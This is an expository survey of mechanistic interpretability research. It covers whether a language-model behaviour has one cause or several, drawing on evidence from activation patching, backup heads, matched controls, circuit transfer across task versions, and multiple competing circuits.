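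### Varying two causes at once

A factorial design changes two possible causes separately and together. For two causes this takes four runs, and the interaction is

(neither changed) − (first changed) − (second changed) + (both changed).

The interaction is zero when the two effects add up. In model B, the warning is 6 when f is 3 and g is 1. It falls to 4 if only f is lowered to 2, to 3 if only g is lowered to 0.5, and to 2 if both are lowered. The interaction is therefore 6 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 1. In model A, g has no effect, so the same four settings give 6, 4, 6 and 4, and the interaction is zero.

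*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary activation patching involves this kind of interaction, between the patched component and everything in the model that bypasses it. Noising, which puts an altered activation into a normal run, measures the component's own effect plus the interaction. Denoising, which puts a normal activation into an altered run, measures only the component's own effect. Model B illustrates the difference, with the plain medical question (f = 3, g = 1) as the normal prompt and the legal story (f = 2, g = 0.5) as the altered one. Noising f lowers the warning from 6 to 4, an effect of 2. Denoising f raises it from 2 to 3, an effect of 1, so the interaction is the remaining 1.

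The gap can change which components look important. On one task in GPT-2 medium, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the two ways of ordering attention heads, where 1 means identical orders. In GPT-2 small, with pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. Interactions shrink as the two prompts become more alike. Researchers favour closely matched pairs because they isolate one difference, but these pairs are also the least likely to reveal that a cause depends on its surroundings. Artificial test models have a similar weakness. Of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, 99 had practically no interaction anywhere, so a method could do well on these models and still fail on one that had learned from text.

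An interaction can reverse an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study in which drinking alcohol promoted infection with a stomach bacterium in younger people and prevented it in older ones. An average over all ages could have shown no effect.

### Backup causes

The same four runs expose a backup cause. This table shows how often a behaviour occurs under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Both present | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Interaction |
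|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cause only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Two causes that add up | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Both causes needed | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | +100 |
| Either cause enough | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | −100 |

In the last row, removing either cause alone doesn't change the behaviour. An experimenter who tested one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for all of the behaviour.

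Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller illustrates it with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have hit only if hers had missed. Mackie's experts could blame the short circuit for the fire because nothing else present that night was enough to start one, a condition that fails when there is a backup cause.

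Preemption is easier to detect than simultaneous overdetermination, because researchers can remove the cause they have already found and search again. In simultaneous overdetermination there is no first cause to remove, and testing every combination of components is impractical. Mueller recommends also adding each candidate where it is normally absent, which reveals causes that are enough on their own. In 2024 he knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expected that when components have similar effects, those effects would usually add up, so removing any one component would make a measurable difference.

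Preemption was already familiar to researchers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a language model and found that another layer compensated. This surprised them because it happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might have prepared it to work with parts missing. Researchers now call this compensation self-repair.

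*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how backup heads compensate when the main heads are removed. It tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing "Mary" to the output. With all three removed, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but froze the backups at their usual outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

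Their search method compares the damage from removing a candidate head before and after the main heads are gone:

score = (damage with the main heads removed) − (damage with the main heads present).

It ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 0.665. Gong and colleagues prove that no such method is reliable, because a completely idle backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until someone removes the main cause.

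### Is a backup really a second cause?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like a backup switching on is often a component that was opposing the main cause all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and identified one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. They then changed these neurons by degrees and tracked other directions downstream. Each one's contribution followed a straight line,

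contribution = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the main signal is gone. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the contribution is −2 normally and 1 after the ablation. The component seems to have switched on, but the same formula held throughout. A dormant backup would have stayed flat until the damage reached some level and then risen. Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could affect, 68 reliably followed the line, and 52 of those were counterweights, with a negative γ. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths that Ahmad and colleagues had held back.

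If a behaviour survives the removal of f because a second route can produce it, the behaviour has more than one cause. But if it survives partly because removing f also weakens a mechanism that suppresses the behaviour, the ablation understates f's contribution and may suggest a second route that does not exist. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single one-word judgement, so their result does not rule out dormant backups elsewhere. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both backup and weakened suppression in one model, Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed, one by one, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying lost nearly all of their strength.

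Rescaling could also explain why other components matter more after one is removed. Transformers rescale the residual stream before reading from it, so removing one component can enlarge the relative share of all the others. Gong and colleagues tested this by holding the rescaling fixed. The known backup heads kept about 80% of their added importance, while other heads lost theirs, so rescaling had distorted the result but did not account for most of the backups' gain.

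### Ruling out accidents

Strong steering in many directions may change what a model does, and removing almost any large component does some damage. A control should therefore be as similar as possible to the proposed cause. If the proposed cause is a direction, the controls should be random directions of the same length, added at the same layer with the same strength. Gong and colleagues built controls for their three main heads by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 sets closest to the real one in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they shifted the output. When they removed these sets instead of the main heads, the search for backups scored 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of those particular heads, not to damage in general.

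Another control replaces the trained network with a random one. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis, which found regions whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had made a great many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect similar cases from AI research, in which probes, SAEs and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose running the same method on B randomised copies of the network and calculating

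p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the customary limit of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues applied this test to BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised copies of the model at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Random networks carry information about which words are in the text, which a probe can use. Méloux and colleagues call this test a very low bar, since a trained network can beat random ones and still allow several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

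Researchers who search many candidates need to correct for multiple comparisons. The emergent-misalignment study ranked 2.1 million latents. If a researcher tested that many and none had any effect, about 105,000 would still pass a 5% significance test. Ahmad and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, at 5%. Six of the 81 directions narrowly missed the corrected threshold, so the researchers did not count them.

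The candidate should also work in new kinds of contexts, not just on new prompts of the kind used to find it. Joshi and colleagues list edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes that failed on new types of text. The new contexts must also separate properties that occurred together in the original data. If every positive review in the data is about films and every negative one is about restaurants, no analysis of those reviews can distinguish a direction for sentiment from one for topic.

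A single-cause account often rests on finding no difference between contexts, but a weak test can miss a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits worked better on words of similar frequency to those used to find them, and found no reliable advantage. They calculated that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it would probably have detected larger ones. They also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. Their procedure detected the difference in these six models, which makes its failure to find one elsewhere more informative.

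### What a single-cause claim must pass

No single test supports the claim that one cause explains a behaviour wherever it occurs. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they use, which rival explanations the evidence leaves open, and where they expect the result to hold. For a single-cause claim, the tests come down to these conditions:

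1. Removing the cause abolishes the behaviour in every context the claim covers, whichever reasonable value replaces it.
2. Adding the cause produces the behaviour where it was absent, whatever the state of other likely causes. If it works only when another signal is present, the claim must name that signal.
3. A proposed circuit is faithful in each context separately, and the behaviour disappears when the circuit is deleted from the full model.
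4. Activations or circuits transfer between contexts in both directions.
5. The effect appears on individual inputs as well as on average.
6. A search repeated after removing the cause finds no backup that can produce the behaviour.
7. The cause outperforms matched random alternatives and randomised networks, after correction for the number of candidates.
8. The result holds in new kinds of context, and any finding of "no difference" states how large a difference the test could have detected.

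## Does a circuit found on one version of a task explain the other versions?

A task such as indirect object identification (IOI) covers many kinds of prompt. The sentence about Mary and John can use Person X and Person Y instead, or include a third person, and the model still has to name whoever receives the drink. If a circuit found on one version also explains the others, that supports a single-cause account of the task. Rai and colleagues tested this on 32 versions of four tasks, after checking what a circuit search returns when two mechanisms really are different.

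### Mixing two tasks on purpose

The addition circuit failed on entity binding, and the binding circuit failed on addition, with a score of 0.12. But the circuit that Rai and colleagues found on an equal mix of the two tasks was faithful to both. The search had either found one general mechanism for both tasks or joined two separate ones. To find out which, the researchers checked how many of the mixed circuit's edges also appeared in the circuits for each task alone.

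| Edges of the mixed circuit | Share |
|---|---|
| In both single-task circuits | 28% |
| Only in the addition circuit | 15% |
| Only in the entity-binding circuit | 55% |
| In neither | 2% |

Almost every edge in the mixed circuit came from one or the other of the two original circuits, so the search had combined parts of them. Each of the three circuits had 5% of the model's edges, so the mixed circuit could not include both originals in full, and it contained only 43% of the addition circuit. It still did as well on addition as the full addition circuit, so much of the other 57% was probably unnecessary.

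In the clearest case, from GPT-2 small, a circuit for sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) scored −0.47 on indirect object identification (IOI), and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequence completion. A circuit found on an equal mix of prompts from the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. When IOI made up only 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit still reached 88% of the IOI score of a circuit found on IOI alone.

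Mixing does not always have this result. When Rai and colleagues used edge attribution patching (EAP), a cruder search method, the mix of addition and binding produced a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on binding. EAP merged the mechanisms in seven of the nine mixtures they tried.

### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

Researchers mix different mechanisms by accident if one task turns out to involve several. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote versions of each task that differed in difficulty, wording or the kind of names in the prompt. They searched for a circuit on 600 prompts of each version and tested it on 200 prompts of another. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out tasks that a model performed badly. This gave 136 pairs of versions, and they tested transfer in both directions.

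| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways. Of the 136 pairs, 101 came from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way.

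In one set of binding prompts, eight objects are in lettered boxes and the question is what one of the boxes contains. Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.80 on those questions, 0.68 on questions about the seventh object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer worked in the opposite direction: the circuit found on eighth-object questions scored 0.93 on those questions and 1.22 on first-object questions. (The paper's main text describes a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, but its full results show that those two scores belong to different circuits.)

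Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Three of these pairs, one in each model, came from replacing the names in IOI with letters. In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on the letter version, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. Other failures were slight. Qwen's eighth-object circuit scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth object, compared with 0.98 for the fourth-object circuit, and this counted as a failure because the gap was just larger than the estimated noise.

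All fourteen transferred scores in these seven pairs were at least 0.39. In the toy models of warnings, separate mechanisms gave scores of 0, while a shared core with additions in both contexts gave 0.5 and 0.33. Even the strongest cases therefore look more like a shared core with additions than separate mechanisms.

### What one-way transfer can mean

Nearly two thirds of the pairs transferred in only one direction, so any conclusion depends heavily on whether one mechanism includes the other or the two only partly overlap. In Llama, the IOI circuit for three people scored 0.98 on prompts with two people, while the circuit for two people scored 0.57 on prompts with three. The three-person circuit seems to include the two-person one, since a mechanism that can pick one name out of three can presumably also pick one out of two.

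A third possibility is that the search found a better circuit on one dataset than on the other. GPT-2's circuit for sentences that mention the giver first scored 0.85 on passive sentences and 0.89 on sentences with an irrelevant clause. The circuits found on those two kinds of sentence scored only 0.52 and 0.56 on those same sentences. The mechanism for one word order seems unlikely to explain passive sentences better than their own mechanism does. More likely, the search missed part of a mechanism that all of these sentences share.

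The criterion for transfer also has weaknesses. It counts only shortfalls, so a circuit that exaggerates the behaviour passes. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, meaning it favoured the right answer almost twice as strongly as the full model did. When noise is low, tiny shortfalls count as failures. In the addition experiments, no circuit fell short by more than about 0.03, yet two of the five pairs count as one-way. Finally, the noise estimate includes variation from the choice of test prompts but not from the search for circuits, even though searches on two halves of the same dataset gave circuits that shared only 58% of their combined edges.

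### A task with one circuit

In all three models, the circuits for sequence completion transferred in both directions between easier and harder versions of the task. In the easiest version, the model reads a repeated list in which Rachel always follows Sam, and has to continue it after "Sam". In harder versions, Rachel follows Sam if the name before Sam was John, but Tom follows if it was Hanna, so the model has to look further back. GPT-2's circuits transferred even though its accuracy fell from 100% on the easiest version to 65% on the hardest. Llama's circuit for the easiest version scored 0.89 on the hardest, the same as the circuit found on that version.

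This supports a single-cause account because the same procedure found failures in other tasks and so could have found them here. Its noise estimates for sequence completion were between 0.03 and 0.075, so it would have detected any larger shortfall. The result also shows that a behaviour can become less reliable while the circuit behind it stays the same. But the versions differed only in difficulty. Rai and colleagues did not try changing the kind of name here, and that was the change under which IOI circuits failed most consistently.

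### Sorting prompts before the search

To keep different mechanisms apart, Rai and colleagues group the prompts before searching for circuits, in four steps:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately, and keep the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score.
2. Compress the resulting list of edges to 20 numbers per prompt.
3. Group prompts with similar numbers, using a standard clustering algorithm.
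4. Search for a circuit in each group.

On mixtures of different tasks, the algorithm put prompts from only one task in each group, in all three models, although it never saw the task labels. Within a task, it separated the two versions in each of the seven pairs whose circuits had not transferred in either direction. For four of these pairs, the groups' circuits clearly explained different versions. Circuits from random groups of the same size did so for two of the seven. On the remaining pairs, the sorted groups were not consistently better than random ones.

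The procedure can also separate prompts that the model handles in the same way. In Llama, it put 199 of the 200 prompts from the easiest version of sequence completion in a group of their own, although the circuits transferred between all versions. The researchers also had to tell the algorithm how many groups to make within a task, because its own rule typically produced ten groups for tasks with two or three versions. They leave open how to assign new prompts to a group, and what to do when nobody can tell what the prompts in a group have in common.

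### Many rules inside the arithmetic circuit

Even a circuit that transfers well can contain many mechanisms. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama-3-8B, and found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP layers in the second half of the model compute the answer.

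They then examined individual neurons in those layers and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Each rule makes the right answer only slightly more likely, but several together can put it ahead of every other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule.

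Removing all the neurons belonging to one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Other rules kept the rest of the answers right. Removing neurons from all the rules that applied to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from other rules.

Whether arithmetic has a single cause depends on how finely the model is analysed. At the level of attention heads and layers, one circuit serves all four operations. But about 45% of the neurons important to each operation are unique to it, so Nikankin and colleagues analyse the neurons as four circuits, each containing many rules.

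Kantamneni and Tegmark give a more unified account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a generalised helix, a spiral that advances as numbers get larger and whose turns repeat at regular intervals. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, much like adding hours on a clock face. The helix also affects the models' subtraction, multiplication and division. The two accounts may be compatible, since neurons that follow different rules could all read from the same helix. The helix would then be a shared core that the rules build on.

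### Facts as sums

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found several mechanisms behind a single answer. They gave the model Pythia-2.8B prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". A model's final scores are approximately a sum of contributions from its components, so they could calculate how much each attention head raised or lowered each possible next word. They identified four kinds of contribution:

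- Subject heads read "Colosseum" and raise words connected with it, such as "Italy" or "Rome".
- Relation heads read "country of" and raise the names of many countries.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers raise many possible answers to the relation, again countries in this case.

"Italy" scores highest because all the contributions raise it. Subject heads act even when their information is irrelevant. For example, one raises "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Some heads serve several kinds of question, while others specialise. One relation head is important for both sports and countries.

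Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a classifier that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the classifier always subtracts 1.5. It answers yes if the score is positive. The number 12 gets 0.5, while 8 and 9 get −0.5 and 7 gets −1.5.

Whether causes interact can also depend on what one measures. For 12, removing either part lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.5, and removing both lowers it to −1.5. The interaction in the score is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the two effects on the score add up. Their effects on the answer do interact, because the answer is yes only when both parts are present.

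The choice of measure can also hide a cause completely. Studies of IOI usually measure the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Chughtai and colleagues point out that this difference leaves out the mechanism that makes the model predict a name, because that mechanism raises both scores.

### Three ways to find a bound object

Earlier studies concluded that models use position to recall which items were paired. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie, the model would locate pie in the second clause and retrieve the person from that clause. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this account on longer lists, using pairs of prompts for which three possible mechanisms would produce different answers.

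In the first prompt of their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into a run on the first.

| What the copied activation carries | Predicted answer |
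|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | Pie |

In Gemma-2-2B with twenty groups of items, position decided the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. The pattern recurred in all nine models tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula combining all three mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the model's predicted probabilities.

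The single-cause account was based largely on lists of two or three pairs. It was right for those lists but failed on longer ones. The three mechanisms may also explain why Rai and colleagues' binding circuits transferred badly between positions, though the match is imperfect. Position dominates at both ends of a list, so the circuits for the first and last objects should resemble each other, but in Llama neither circuit transferred to the other's position.

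A model can have parallel routes to an answer even within one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their attribution graph shows a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin alongside a shortcut that skips Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so the longer route can determine the answer despite the shortcut. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and don't claim to know how common they are.

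### Grammar within and across languages

German articles offer another way to test what versions of a task have in common, because one article can serve several grammatical roles. "Der" marks a masculine subject, but also a feminine noun in the dative or genitive case. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, asked whether models choose articles by a rule based on gender and case or by memorised associations. They trained changes to a model's weights to replace one article with another in a single grammatical setting, such as "der" with "die" for subjects, while explicitly discouraging any change in the other settings.

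The changes often spilled over into unrelated settings anyway, and the most affected neurons overlapped substantially. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the six models they tested rely at least partly on memorised associations. Spillover in a transfer test would normally suggest a shared mechanism, and these settings do seem to share something, though apparently not an abstract rule. The evidence against a rule is only moderate, because even a model that followed the rule perfectly would need some way to produce the word "der", and every setting that calls for "der" could use the same neurons for that step.

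There is better evidence of a shared mechanism across languages. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, studied three constructions, one of which is the agreement of subject and verb. They compared sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", and trained a direction *a*, of length 1, to carry the difference. If **b** is the activation for one sentence and **s** the activation for the other, they replaced **b** with

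**b** + (**s** · *a* − **b** · *a*)*a*.

This copies the reading along *a* and leaves everything else unchanged. A direction trained in one language also changed the verb in other languages. The result held for all three constructions in four models, across fifteen languages in total. The directions transferred much less well to other constructions and to the same sentences with unrelated words as the answers, so they did not simply disrupt the model.

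The effect was weaker between languages with less similar grammar, which suggests that the mechanism is only partly shared. A researcher who tested only English and Dutch might therefore conclude that one mechanism serves all languages equally well. For the two kinds of agreement studied, grammatical distance seemed to matter more in larger models.

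## If two circuits look different, are the mechanisms different?

Rai and colleagues judged their 136 pairs of task versions by running each version's circuit on the other version's prompts. Comparing the circuits' edges is quicker. The usual measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of edges the circuits share by the number found in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 50 in common, have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. Researchers have found many cases of low overlap, which looks like evidence for a multi-cause account.

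### Circuits that follow the wording

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, searched for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement. The prompts came from several templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for different words. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI).

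People can word a task in countless ways, so Wu, Tonin and Cevher doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for one. They also examined models trained to keep most of their weights at zero. With so few weights in use, these models might have used one circuit for every template. Circuits for different templates did overlap more as the weights became sparser. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the models may just have been reusing their few remaining parts for everything.

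*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits for individual IOI prompts, which varied across two name orders and 15 wordings. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two families, one for each name order, while Pythia-160M's formed smaller groups that followed the wording.

Their method also identifies the signals that determine which tokens an attention head attends to. One head in GPT-2 moves the recipient's name to the output in both families, but it receives very different signals in each. In a prompt where Jack and Kelly go to the garden and Jack gives someone a basketball, four earlier heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair, which causes the head to attend to her name. When the recipient's name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of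 the signals, and Franco and colleagues consider them suggestive. If we compared only the components, we would count this head as shared and miss the difference in its input.

Both studies mainly found structural differences between circuits. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on the other's prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher give one example of a failure, in which patching a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt made the model favour singular verbs on another.

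### The same copying task with rarer words

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits can look different when the mechanism is the same. They used a copying task in which the model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The conditions differed only in how often the words appeared in the model's training text. Four used words from a single frequency band each, and a fifth, the control, drew from all four bands in proportion to word frequency. The researchers ran the search algorithm ACDC three times for each condition, with fresh prompts each time, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

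The circuits seemed to specialise by frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands (0.385 against 0.366 in the largest model). In that model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% of answers right on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands got only 72% right on the rarer words. Rai and colleagues would probably have counted a gap like this as one-way transfer.

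Bayat Makou and colleagues tested what the differences do by starting with a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions, then adding the edges that appeared in only one. Edges that served only rare words should have improved accuracy only on rare words. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the added edges contributed.

| Model | Share of a circuit's edges found in all conditions | Gain in their own condition | Gain in other conditions |
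|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 74% | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 51% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 36% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 39% | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27% | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The edges helped almost as much in the other conditions as in their own, while the same number of random edges added only one to three points. In the largest model, the circuits overlapped least, yet 97% of the gain carried over to the other conditions. About 90% of the band-specific edges turned up in only one of the three searches, so they are weak evidence about the band.

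The core performed poorly by itself in the larger models, reaching only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. But the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The searches had found largely the same mechanism, but each missed some edges.

An interchange test that didn't use the circuits supported the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the activation at the last token with one from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output followed the imported activation at least 94% of the time, nearly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

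Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization". They attribute it to how ACDC prunes alternative routes, since a small change in wording can alter which routes remain. The one real effect of frequency was that the models settled on their final prediction later for rare words (78–90% of the way through their layers) than for common ones (61–72%).

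### Two ways to leave an edge out

The result depends on how strictly researchers test a circuit. An edge-level test keeps only the connections that the search selected, while the more common source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component.

In Pythia-1.4B, the core that all conditions shared was about 12% accurate in the edge-level test and about 97% accurate in the source-level test. A researcher who used only the source-level test would think the core was nearly complete, and would not discover that it needs more edges or that different sets of edges can complete it.

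### Could the tests have missed a second mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this in their six small transformers with two rules. One rule, copying a word from the prompt, depended on attention heads, and the other, answering from a memorised table, depended on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

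The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms this distinct. But two rules in different types of layer are an easy case, and Bayat Makou and colleagues do not claim that their procedure would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a pretrained model.

A small specialisation also remains possible. The table shows an advantage of about two percentage points for the edges' own condition, which was statistically reliable in all five models. The researchers attribute this advantage to their original method of replacing missing activations, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. But with zeros, the three largest models gave almost no correct answers, so an advantage would have been hard to detect in them. With average activations, the advantage was not significant in any model, though only 66% of the gain carried over in the largest.

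The study covers one family of models. ACDC keeps or deletes an edge at all token positions at once, so it could miss two mechanisms that use the same edge at different positions. The researchers also did not look for different features inside a component, the level at which Franco and colleagues found different signals entering the same head.

On a second task, subject-verb agreement, 94–99% of the gain from band-specific edges carried over to other bands. This result is compatible with the template clusters that Wu, Tonin and Cevher found on agreement, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the sentence pattern. A model could use one mechanism for both rare and common nouns and another for a different kind of sentence.

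In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that differing circuits are interchangeable. Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of published settings. The median pair shared 4% of its edges. Interchangeable circuits should get the same examples right, but these agreed hardly more than by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Many of the circuits were bad. A third had only ten edges, and the smallest were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even among large circuits that were right 95% of the time.

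The copying circuits may have the same weakness. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were either both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. Their average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%, and at those accuracies two circuits with unrelated errors would match on 79–92% of examples. The circuits seem interchangeable on average but seem to fail on different prompts. The full models make few errors on this task, so the failures may come from what each circuit leaves out.

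### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the criteria of mechanistic interpretability allow only one explanation of a behaviour. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

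Eighty-five circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. The researchers listed the logic gates that each circuit's neurons could represent and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, choosing an algorithm and then searching for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, and not both", which checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Another is "A without B, or B without A", which checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, meaning that changing the activations matched to a step always had the effect the algorithm predicted. There were 159 such matches between the two algorithms and the network's activations.

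As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. These networks are tiny, so the counts don't indicate how many explanations a language model would allow.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in GPT-2. They searched for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges but shared only 96, or 4.1% of their combined edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit still chose the right name on every prompt. They also found a circuit of three edges, and could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of those edges.

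Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that such alternatives coexist in normal operation, unlike the backup heads involved in self-repair, which take over only after damage. Their figures give some reason to doubt this. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, although 1,193 of the second circuit's edges remained. The second circuit can do the task alone, but it did not preserve performance in the damaged model. The results show that GPT-2 contains several subnetworks capable of the task, but not that it normally uses them as separate mechanisms.

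### Degeneracy in the model or in the search

In biology, degeneracy means that structurally different elements do the same job. In the genetic code, for example, the triplets GAA and GAG both stand for the same amino acid. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare their circuits to this, but they distinguish three reasons why a search might return different circuits:

- The search is unstable and returns different edges each time.
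- Several small subgraphs meet the criteria equally well.
- The model contains several independent routes to the behaviour.

Only the last of these, independent routes, is degeneracy in the model itself, as in biology, and only it supports a multi-cause account. The copying results are direct evidence for the other two. They are also compatible with independent routes, but establishing those would require removing several circuits from the model, separately and together.

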